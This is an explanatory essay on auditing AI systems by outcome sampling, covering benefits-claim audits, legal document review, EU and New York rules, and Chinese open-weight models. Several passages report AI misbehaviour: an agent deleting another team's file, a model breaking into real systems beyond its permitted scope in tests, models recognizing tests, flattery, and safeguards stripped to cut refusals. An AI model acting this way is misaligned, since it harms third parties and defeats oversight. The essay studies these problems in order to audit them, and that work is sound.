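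Overlooked errors are worse, because the risk limit no longer holds. Suppose reviewers see the AI's decision and tend to defer to it, approving half of its mistakes. A true error rate of 2.4% then looks like 1.2%, and the audit will falsely confirm the claimed error rate after about 1,750 reviews on average. Reviewers should therefore decide each claim before they see the AI's answer.

Rechecking only the flagged files would take little work, since a sample of 1,000 would produce about 20, but it would remove the reviewers' false alarms and leave the errors they had missed. The measured error rate would then be too low, which favors the office. Having two people decide every sampled claim separately and a third settle their disagreements is fairer. If each of the two misjudges 1% of cases and the correlation between their mistakes is 0.25, they will both be wrong about the same claim 0.26%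 of the time. A true error rate of 1% would then be measured as about 1.25%, provided the third person is always right. The auditors could still confirm the claimed error rate, but they would need about 2,200 files instead of 960, and at least two people to read each one.

Auditors can also try to correct for reviewers' mistakes with arithmetic. If reviewers wrongly flag a share f of correct decisions and miss a share m of wrong ones, then

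true rate = (observed rate − f) / (1 − f − m).

With an observed error rate of 1.98% and both kinds of reviewer mistake at 1%, the correction gives a true rate of 1%. But if f, the rate at which reviewers mark correct decisions as errors, were really 0.5%, the corrected rate would be 1.5%. The auditors could measure f by giving reviewers files whose answers were already certain, but they would need about 9,500 such files to know it to within 0.2 percentage points. It is usually better to have reviewers work more carefully than to correct for their mistakes afterward.

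### Using an AI to guide the sampling

Reviewers spend most of their time confirming decisions that were right. Financial auditors have the same problem when checking a company's transactions, and some now have AI systems that predict which entries are wrong. An AI that worked well on other companies' books may do badly on the next set, so its predictions alone cannot support a conclusion. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapts the election method so that auditors can benefit from these predictions without having to trust them.

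The audit measures the share of money misstated instead of the share of entries that are wrong. Suppose the office paid three claims $1,000, $600 and $400, and the second payment should have been $450. The office misstated a quarter of a payment that makes up 30% of the money, so the misstated share is 0.25 × 0.30, or 7.5%. The audit produces a range for this share, and auditors can decide in advance how narrow the range must be and how likely it must be to contain the true share. To find the range, they run a betting game like the office's against every possible share at once and discard each share whose statistic passes the threshold.

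Large payments matter more, so auditors should examine them more often. To keep this from distorting the estimate, they give less weight to payments that were more likely to be picked. If f is the misstated fraction of a payment, π its share of the money and q its chance of selection, the first draw gives the estimate

Z = f × π / q.

The average of Z over all possible draws is the true misstated share, as long as every misstated payment has some chance of selection. If q were exactly proportional to f × π, every draw would give the same value of Z, and the auditors would learn the share after very few draws. They don't know f before they check the payments, but the AI may be able to predict it.

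One method selects payments with probability proportional to their size multiplied by the AI's predicted error. This is efficient if the auditors know how far off the predictions can be, but risky otherwise, because a badly misstated payment with a predicted error near zero would almost never be selected.

For an AI of unknown accuracy, Shekhar and colleagues draw payments by size alone and use the AI's predictions to correct for chance variation in which payments are drawn. The AI has scored every payment, so the auditors know what average score to expect in their sample. If the sampled scores are unusually high, the sample probably contains more than its share of errors, and the auditors lower their estimate. The correction depends on how well the scores have matched the reviewers' findings so far, and shrinks toward zero if they don't match. Because the correction averages zero whatever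 the scores are, the guarantee holds even if the AI's predictions are worthless, though a poor AI makes the audit slower.

In simulations, drawing payments by size needed far fewer reviews than giving every payment an equal chance, especially when a few payments were much larger than the rest. Using predictions within 10% of the truth to guide the draw reduced the number further. Shekhar and colleagues also tested the luck correction with predictions made by mixing the true errors with varying amounts of random noise. It saved many reviews when the predictions were good but few when they were poor.

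They also used 21,616 house sales in King County, with sale prices as the reported amounts. The correction helped more when the correlation between predictions and errors was 0.82 than when it was 0.71. But a model had generated the errors from features of the houses, and a similar model then predicted them from the same features, which is probably easier than predicting real mistakes. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers helped pay for the research.

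The benefits office would have to adapt the method. The method weights claims by the amount paid, so auditors would never draw a refused claim, even though a wrong refusal may be the most harmful mistake the office makes. The auditors would have to weight claims by the amount requested instead, or sample refusals separately.

A second AI judge could still save the office a lot of work. In the earlier example, where the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the models disagreed on 1,960 of the 100,000 claims (about 2%), and the office's decision was wrong in half of these. If auditors took about 9% of their sample from these claims and the rest from claims on which the models agreed, then weighted the results to correct for the oversampling, they could estimate the error rate just as precisely with about 40% fewer reviews.

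### Groups that the average hides

An office can meet its 2% limit overall and still treat one group badly. Suppose 2,000 of March's applicants have irregular incomes, and the office gets 10% of their claims wrong, or 200. It also gets 0.8% of the other 98,000 wrong, or 784. The overall error rate is just under 1%, so the auditors will probably confirm the claim after about 960 reviews. Only about 19 of those reviews will involve people with irregular incomes, and they will turn up about two errors, too few to show a pattern.

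To test the 2% limit for this group, the auditors have to draw a separate sample from it. As in elections, the number of reviews needed hardly falls when the group is smaller, so they need at least 296 here too. If the group's error rate were 1%, they would need to review nearly half of its files. Testing ten groups would take up to ten times as much work as testing one.

The auditors don't need a stricter test for each group if the office claims that every group is within the limit. If that claim is false, at least one group is over the limit, and that group has at most a 5% chance of passing its test. The chance that every group passes is therefore also at most 5%. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give this argument for elections with several winners and losers. It doesn't apply if the auditors publish a separate verdict for each group. If ten groups were all over the limit and the auditors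 tested each on its own sample, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 40%.

Auditors may also want to know whether an AI treats two groups differently. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested this kind of audit on models that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. An auditor queried each model about up to 4,000 people, one at a time, and tried to decide whether its results for men and women differed by more than five percentage points. The researchers repeated each audit 20 times.

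The first measure was the difference in how often the model predicted a high income. When the real difference was about 17 points, the auditor detected it every time, after an average of 191 queries for one model. For another model, with a difference of 9 points, the average was 2,349 queries, and a quarter of the audits ended without a verdict.

The second measure counted only people who actually had high incomes, and compared how often the model classified the men and the women correctly. One model's difference was 7.5 points, over the limit, but 80% of the audits were inconclusive. This measure is harder to audit, partly because it includes fewer people, but it is more useful for the benefits office. Two groups may have different approval rates because their incomes differ, but people who qualify should be equally likely to get paid whichever group they belong to. Auditors cannot measure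 this from the AI's decisions alone, because they must first establish who qualifies.

Seeing the raw scores behind the model's decisions helped the auditor on the first measure, reducing the average for the model with the 9-point difference from 2,349 queries to 708. Anyone running a private copy of an open-weight model can see such scores. But on the second measure, the scores brought no consistent gain and sometimes prevented a verdict that the decisions alone would have allowed. A difference in average scores is also not the same as a difference in decisions. Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim exact error guarantees for their test, and they studied only two groups at a time.

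### Random samples in legal document review

American courts have used sampling to check software for years. In a lawsuit, each side must give the other the relevant documents it holds, and a large company may have millions of documents. Lawyers use keyword searches or trained software to pick out the relevant ones. The other side never sees the discarded documents, and the company has little reason to look hard for those that damage its case. Lawyers can test the search by reading a random sample of the discarded documents. The share that is relevant is called elusion.

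In *City of Rockford, et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc., et al* (2018), a case about drug prices, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered a sample to check a document search. The drug company objected to the expense but gave no evidence of the cost. Judge Iain Johnston held that the sample was a reasonable way to check the search, which need not be perfect, and accepted a confidence level of 95% with a margin of two percentage points. Lawyers used this check on searches by trained software, and the judge saw no reason why it would not also work on the keyword search in this case. The sample tests the result regardless of the method that produced it, as a recount of paper ballots does.

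A sample of 2,399 documents is enough for a precision of two percentage points, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) remarks on the profession's "odd fixation" with the number. But in a discarded pile of a million documents, two percentage points is 20,000 documents, which may be more than the company handed over.

A better measure is recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (Gilbert, 2018), a judge's order in a case about the chicken industry, sets out how to estimate it. When a company uses trained software, lawyers draw 500 documents that the review marked relevant, 500 that people rejected and 2,000 that the software excluded. They mix all 3,000, and an expert decides whether each is relevant without knowing which group it came from.

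Suppose the three piles hold 100,000, 200,000 and 1,000,000 documents, and the expert finds 450, 10 and 40 relevant ones in the samples. Scaling up gives 90,000 relevant documents found, 4,000 that people wrongly rejected and 20,000 that the software missed. Recall is

90,000 / (90,000 + 4,000 + 20,000) ≈ 79%.

The review missed about a fifth of the relevant documents, even though only 2% of the documents the software discarded were relevant. Under the order, recall (the share of relevant documents found) of around 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but does not prove it, because the importance of the missed documents also matters. A review done entirely by people has to pass a similar test, also with 3,000 documents.

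If the sample turns up too many relevant documents, the company must continue the review and may have to repeat the test. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) warns that repeating a test until it succeeds undermines its statistical guarantee. Suppose the rule is to stop when a sample of 300 contains nothing relevant, and 1% of the discarded pile is relevant. One sample has about a 5% chance of passing, but if the pile doesn't improve between attempts, the chance that at least one of ten samples passes is about 40%. The benefits office could likewise abuse its audit by discarding a bad sample and asking for a new one. The auditors should carry T forward, or wait until the office has fixed the problem and then audit a later month.

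Courts have also allowed sampling to test the people who train the software. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) suspected that Uber's reviewers were marking too few documents as relevant and that the software was learning from their mistakes. In July, Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 documents that its reviewers had marked irrelevant at the start of training, according to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026). He wrote that there was "no real way to answer that question without data". The order lets the FTC check the reviewers' decisions for itself, whereas under the *Broiler Chicken* order the company's own expert decides and the other side sees only the relevant documents. Hixson refused to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85% because the deadline was 11 days away.

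DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) describes *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided on July 1, as the first federal ruling to accept generative AI making the final decision on which documents are relevant. The plaintiffs had not challenged that use, but they did ask for elusion estimates and error rates. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) explains that the judge refused because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn produced. LinkedIn had said that people were checking samples of the AI's work, but it did not have to share the results.

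The refusal protects companies from expensive disputes based only on suspicion. It also makes it harder for the other side to find out whether anything is missing, since a sample of the discarded documents is often the best way to check. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR* notes that the ruling sets no precedent. The ruling relied on an earlier order in the case that required LinkedIn only to disclose its use of such software.

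Litigants can avoid this problem by agreeing on the test in advance. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes an agreed order in *James v. Cerebras*, entered six days after the LinkedIn ruling. The order requires sampling of the discarded documents at 95% confidence and allows elusion of at most 3%. Courts can also require disclosure of the results. A January 2023 order, available on FindLaw, required Deal Genius to disclose how many documents it had discarded, how many of those it had sampled and how many in the sample were relevant.

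In August 2026 a court ordered a statistical sampling protocol for producing an AI service's outputs and its subscribers' private prompts. Twigger discusses the order in *Verifiable Sampling for AI Prompts and Outputs*.

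## Harms that outcome audits miss

Election audits work partly because elections are unusually easy to audit. Everyone agrees that the question is who got the most votes, and the marks on the ballots settle it. The number of ballots is fixed, and officials can list the boxes that hold them. If the reported winner is wrong, a recount can usually identify the right one before anybody takes office. Decisions on benefits claims are nearly as easy to audit, because the rules usually define a right answer, the office can list its claims, and it can pay a wrongly refused applicant later. Many other uses of AI lack at least one of these features.

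Outcome audits miss some harms because they lack a single question. In Gray Swan's test, the agent that had to free up storage space did so by deleting a file that another team was using. Auditors who checked only the amount of free space would have counted the job as a success. In the benefits office, an audit of decisions would not reveal that the model had copied one applicant's income into another applicant's letter. Auditors can add questions, but somebody has to think of each one first and define what counts as an error.

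### When the AI changes the choice

Rivest's definition of software independence does not cover a touchscreen that influences voters by showing one candidate's name slightly brighter. If the brighter name sways 1% of voters, the paper ballots will record the choices they made, and even a full hand count will confirm the result. This exclusion is sensible for a voting machine, which mainly records choices, but it is less suited to chatbots, which often help people make choices.

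In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had people talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a real election. About 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential vote. The chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. The chatbots relied mostly on factual claims and evidence, some of which were false.

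An auditor could mark a false claim in one of these conversations as an error, but could not do the same with the voter's final choice. A voter who changed sides may have believed a falsehood or learned something true. The influence shows up only as a difference between groups that researchers have assigned at random, so auditors need an experiment instead of a sample of past cases. A standard design needs about

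n = 16 s² / d²

people in each group, where d is the shift to detect and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the shift and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If s is 20 points, each group needs 400 people to detect a shift of four points, 6,400 for one point and 640,000 for a tenth of a point. A shift too small for any affordable experiment could still matter in a race like the one in Florida's 13th district, which Buchanan won by 0.15% of the vote.

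Researchers can run such an experiment on a private copy of an open-weight model without anyone's permission. But Lin and colleagues' chatbots argued for whichever candidate their instructions named, so someone who studied only the weights would not know which candidate a given chatbot would argue for.

Flattery has the further problem that people like it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people who got flattering answers about personal conflicts became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet rated those answers more highly than less flattering ones. An operator who relied on complaints or user ratings to find bad outcomes would conclude that the flattering version was better.

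### Harm that appears later

Software that an AI agent writes can pass every test and still contain a flaw that a criminal exploits two years later. Human programmers make such mistakes too. The code containing the Heartbleed bug, for example, came out in March 2012, and the public learned of the bug in April 2014.

Suppose an agent makes 100,000 changes to programs in a month, 1% of them leave a serious flaw, and people discover 3% of the remaining flaws each month. They will have found 30 of the 1,000 flaws after one month, about 306 after a year and about 519 after two years. Auditors who counted known flaws after the first month would report an error rate of 0.03%, when the true rate was 1%. If they waited until people had found half the flaws, their audit would probably describe a model the operator had already replaced.

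Auditors can review a sample of the changes themselves before any failures appear, though they will miss some flaws, as reviewers of voting-machine code did. For properties that someone can state exactly, such as memory safety, a machine-checked proof can rule out a flaw on the day the agent writes the code. Other delayed harms can't be detected that early. If a tutoring program weakens children's ability to work alone, their teachers may need a year or more to notice, and by then other teachers, other programs and a summer holiday could also explain the change.

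### Harm too rare for a random sample

By the 3/n rule, auditors need about three million cases without a failure to show that a system fails in at most one case in a million. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take about 750 person-years. The benefits office would need two and a half years just to decide that many claims. An audit like the office's, which tolerates some errors, would need about six million cases without a failure if the auditors set its factors for half the claimed rate. Yet a chatbot that failed once in a million requests would fail a thousand times a day if it answered a billion requests daily.

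A targeted search finds failures this rare better than random sampling does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did during a task, and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts from other tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and found in them a fourth incident, from January.

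Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. A random sample of three million transcripts would have had only about a 2.5% chance of including any of the four.

However, the search doesn't provide a risk limit. Its first pass filtered out about 472 million transcripts. If people read 3,000 of these at random and found no incident, up to 0.1%, or about 470,000, could still contain one. That many missed incidents is very unlikely, but this judgment depends on knowledge of how the tests worked and confidence in the filter. Using Claude to review Claude's actions also leaves room for shared blind spots.

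Harm that is rare overall can be common in particular conditions. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. In the separate AISI tests with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Auditors who know which conditions are dangerous can sample them heavily, but they often learn which conditions are dangerous from the first serious incident.

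### Harm that nobody can undo

Those nine runs affected real people and organizations. AISI had records of the runs, but counting the results again could not undo what the model had done. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests, which may prevent this from happening again.

Rivest divides security measures into those that prevent a fault and those that detect one. Detection is more useful when people can repair the damage, and it can deter misconduct if they can identify who was responsible. An outcome audit is a form of detection. If an AI system gives a patient a fatal dose, an audit cannot save that patient, though it may deter the hospital from running the system carelessly again.

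Waiting for outcomes makes least sense when one failure would be a catastrophe. Suppose a deployment will handle a million requests. To keep the chance of any failure below 1%, its failure rate must be below about one in 100 million. Showing this by the 3/n rule would take 300 million requests without a failure, 300 times as many as the deployment will handle. If those were real requests, the operator would have to take the risk many times over to measure it.

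### Uses that nobody records

Auditors cannot sample from a complete list of an open-weight model's uses because nobody can compile one. In a 2024 report, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, said that people can run a downloaded model on their own computers without sharing data with its developer. This helps a hospital protect patient records, but it also means the developer cannot see or moderate what people do with the model, or withdraw their access. Deleting the files from a site such as Hugging Face achieves little once users can pass copies to one another. Mistral released one of its early models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

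Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out that oversight depends on users being open about what they do, and malicious users won't be. Sites that host models show some of this activity, including many modified versions, but people often test those versions less thoroughly than the originals. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that licence terms are also hard to enforce. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release, and encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards and documentation beforehand.

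Suppose 30% of a model's use passes through hosting companies that let auditors sample it, and the auditors find that 0.1% of this use is harmful. Without records of the other 70%, the harmful share of all use could be anywhere from 0.03% to 70.03%. The true figure is surely near the bottom of that range, but the auditors can't assume that private use resembles hosted use, because people with something to hide have a reason to avoid the hosts.

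The gap is smaller for very large models. NTIA expected these to run mostly in commercial data centers, and few people own hardware that can hold a model as large as Kimi K3. The gap also doesn't prevent an audit of a single deployment. The benefits office can keep a complete record of its own claims regardless of how others use their copies of the model. The developer of a closed model could in principle record nearly all use, but outsiders would need its cooperation to sample the records and some assurance that it had not left any out.

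### What access to weights can offer instead

These gaps support another argument for giving outsiders the weights. When nobody can check outcomes in time, people must decide whether to use a model from the evidence available beforehand, much of which comes from inspecting and testing the model. People who would bear the risk have good reason not to leave this work entirely to the developer, and with the weights they can do much of it themselves.

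The argument gives a good reason to collect such evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence any stronger. Models may still recognize when they are being tested, and nobody can yet read a large model's weights well enough to rule out hidden behavior. The argument also supports giving access to selected examiners as much as it supports publication. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, publishing its weights for outsiders to investigate would also give the weights to anyone who wanted such a weapon. Özcan and colleagues therefore propose that developers open a model only after credible evidence shows that they can manage its risks.

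### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) tries to establish safety without waiting for outcomes. One part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably stop most of the remaining threats. The report assesses irreversible threats separately from reversible ones. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognizing tests more often than the company believes or gaining abilities suddenly as they get larger.

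Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

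METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The review therefore doesn't show what outsiders could have learned by examining the weights. But even with a developer's knowledge of its own models, Anthropic convinced the reviewers mainly because the models could not do enough damage. So outsiders with only the weights would probably struggle to make a stronger case.

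A model's limited ability is a good reason for confidence, because the outcome depends less on how the model would behave if it had the chance. But the next model may not have the same limits. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Users can also train an open-weight model further and connect it to new tools after release, so a test on release day can't show the limit of what it will ever be able to do.

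The public has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a sound reason, but the redactions leave readers much less able to check the findings than observers of an election audit, who can watch the dice rolls and look at the ballots.

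Outside review can still expose weak arguments. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low". But reviewers cannot compare such a conclusion with a series of known results, as election officials can compare machine counts with hand counts year after year. The nearest substitute is a record of smaller failures, such as the break-ins that showed how much Anthropic's pre-release checks had missed.

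## Disclosure duties, audit rights and what follows a failed audit

The European Union accepts published weights in place of some of the evidence it requires from developers of closed models. Its 2024 AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, and stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those that decide who gets public benefits.

### What developers of open models need not do

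Under Article 53 of the Act, the developer of a general-purpose model has four main duties. It must keep technical documentation for regulators on how it trained and tested the model and where the data came from. It must give documentation to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

The first two duties don't apply if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or make large users negotiate separate terms, so many open-weight models don't qualify.

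A model that poses "systemic risk" doesn't qualify either, and its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per token for each weight in use. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so it would cross the line at

10^25 / (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens.

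Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, so K3 is probably over the threshold. But NVIDIA's page lists the amount of K3's training text as undisclosed, so outsiders cannot do the calculation.

The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the exemption: open models help research and economic growth, and a developer that publishes the weights, architecture and usage information has already been highly transparent. The second reason is valid for only some of the four claims an outsider might check about the benefits office.

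Someone testing a property of the released model, such as whether it treats two names alike, will learn more from the weights than from the developer's documentation. The documentation is better for properties of training, but regulators lose it under the exemption. The preamble partly reflects this by keeping the training summary and the copyright policy, because an open release may reveal little about the data. Only the weights help in checking which model a host is running. Neither the weights nor the documentation would show whether March's decisions were right, or whether the office should have refused a particular applicant.

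A separate exemption, in Article 2, covers whole AI systems released under open licences, but it does not apply to high-risk systems or prohibited uses. The benefits office would therefore have the same duties whether its model was open or closed. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change this exemption. The amended Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about information and technical access. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless they supply general-purpose models. An office that simply downloaded Kimi K3 would apparently still need an agreement with Moonshot.

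### Logs under the AI Act

The Act's rules for high-risk systems come closer to checking what a system does in use. The system must log events automatically, and both its provider and the organization using it must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The provider must also collect and analyze data on the system's performance in use. Regulators can demand the source code only after tests and documents have proved insufficient.

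None of this applies to the benefits office yet. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules for systems like the office's take effect on December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI built into regulated products follow on August 2, 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the July amendments, cites late technical standards and national authorities' slow start as reasons for the delay. By October, only one of the standards had appeared.

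Even when the rules apply, the logs will be a weak record of outcomes. The provider and the office hold them, and neither has to give a copy to anyone outside. The logs record what the software did but don't include the applicant's earnings. An auditor who arrived in November to check March's decisions might also find that the office had lawfully deleted the logs.

Under Article 43, the provider of a benefits system assesses its own compliance, so no outside auditor is required. Only some other systems, such as certain biometric ones, need a notified body. *Can AI be Auditable?*, by Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), describes notified bodies as independent organizations that governments designate to assess high-risk systems. It also reports that outsiders don't regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

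The July amendments let an organization using an AI system process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect bias. But one condition is that no other party gets access to the data, so the office could not rely on this permission to share it with an outside auditor.

### Audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The platform picks the auditor, who must not have sold it related consulting services in the previous year and cannot charge a fee that depends on the result. The first reports came out in late 2024. They mainly assess whether a platform met its legal duties, including its duty to study and reduce the risks it creates. The Act sets no maximum error rate for decisions such as removing posts, so auditors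 have no figure like the office's 2% to test against.

Large platforms must also send a record of each moderation decision to a public database, which comes closer to recording outcomes. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci examined 353 million entries from the eight largest social media platforms, covering the database's first 100 days. They found that a remarkable share was inconsistent with the platforms' own transparency reports, and that X had the most inconsistencies. Because the platforms had written both sets of records, the comparison could reveal contradictions but not which version was true.

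Researchers can get some evidence directly. The Act gives them access to a platform's public data, and since October 2025 approved researchers have also been able to apply for internal data through a national regulator. The regulator decides whether the request is justified, so the platform cannot pick friendly researchers. Access has been difficult in practice. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Two months earlier, it had issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over the same issue.

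### New York City's hiring-tool audits

Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the share of candidates the tool selects from each sex and ethnic group, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. The employer must post these ratios on its website.

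The law uses real hiring data where there are enough, which provides more than a test of the model would. But it measures only who was selected, not who was qualified, so a tool that picked people at random would get nearly perfect ratios. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that posts a terrible result has still complied.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Nathan Matias and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the disclosures required by New York City's Local Law 144. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer that posts nothing is exempt or is hiding a bad audit.

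City inspectors have not closed this gap. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

| Rules | Who picks the auditor | Who holds the records | What the public sees | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, for a benefits system, from December 2027 | Nobody; the provider assesses itself | The provider and the office | An entry in an EU database | Regulators can order corrections or withdraw the system |
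| Digital Services Act | The platform | The platform | The audit report, with redactions, and the platform's response | The platform must act on the recommendations or explain why not; the Commission can impose fines |
| New York City | The employer or the tool's vendor | The employer or the vendor | Selection rates and impact ratios | Nothing; fines are for a missing audit or notice |

In all three, the organization being examined keeps the records, and no auditor has to draw a random sample of decisions and determine whether they were right.

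### Chinese models and the House report

American lawmakers have proposed judging models partly by where they come from. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They warn that a company adopting a model also takes on "the influence of those who developed and trained it" (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). They compare the models to Huawei telecom equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion program to remove, and say a model's behavior may differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

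According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen, on servers in the United States, in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer exchanges a day. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a Moonshot model, but the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. The report also cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics.

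With published weights, outsiders can settle that last allegation for any topic they think to test. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of ordinary requests, but in 27.2% of requests that said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could have caused the difference. By the formula for comparing two groups, about 420 programs of each kind are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size. But no number of clean comparisons would rule out a trigger that nobody had thought of, which is closer to what the chairmen fear.

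Publishing the weights also lets anyone test how easily a model's safeguards can be removed, but it enables users to remove them too. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report says that testers cut the refusal rate of the newest model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for about $4,400.

Other allegations depend on evidence that is not in the weights. The chairmen accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train on them. The American companies' account records are much better evidence of that than the weights. The weights also cannot show that Beijing intends to make other countries dependent on its models.

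Smalley (2026) lists the main remedies in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The chairmen want an American program to build open-weight models, a standard for recording a model's origin, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to have the government evaluate such models systematically.

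A ban doesn't require proof that a model is malicious, which is an advantage when nobody can prove that it isn't, but enforcing a ban is harder. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports Cisco research suggesting that a country-of-origin label can hide the older models from which a product inherited its behavior. Composer 2 is an obvious example. A bill of materials would help only if suppliers filled it in truthfully or somebody could test the product against the published originals.

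Supporters of open models had made their case four months earlier, when a ban was already under discussion in Washington. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter while arguing against a ban, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that "having more models is a good thing". The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 200 signatories, including DoorDash and CrowdStrike. They argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while open weights let many researchers find and fix weaknesses. They concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", and they do not mention China.

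CrowdStrike's experiment supports the signatories, because the weights helped outsiders find a real defect. It doesn't address the chairmen's worry about defects that such experiments miss. That worry is a good reason to keep a model whose developer answers to a hostile government out of a power grid, where a single hidden fault could do irreversible damage. It is a weaker reason to ban Airbnb's assistant, because Airbnb can compare a sample of the assistant's answers with its booking records. Airbnb would learn more about the harm to customers from that comparison than from where the model was developed.

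### Who should do the audit

An outcome audit law for the benefits office would have to address the auditor first. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales. The first measures who controls the auditor, and the second measures how many technical components the auditor's tools share with the system under audit. The third measures how well the evidence resists tampering, ranking it by who could falsify it. The audit's grade is the lowest of the three scores. If a regulator appointed the auditor, but the auditor used the office's AI model to read the AI's own account of its work, the audit would score 3, 0 and 0, for a grade of 0.

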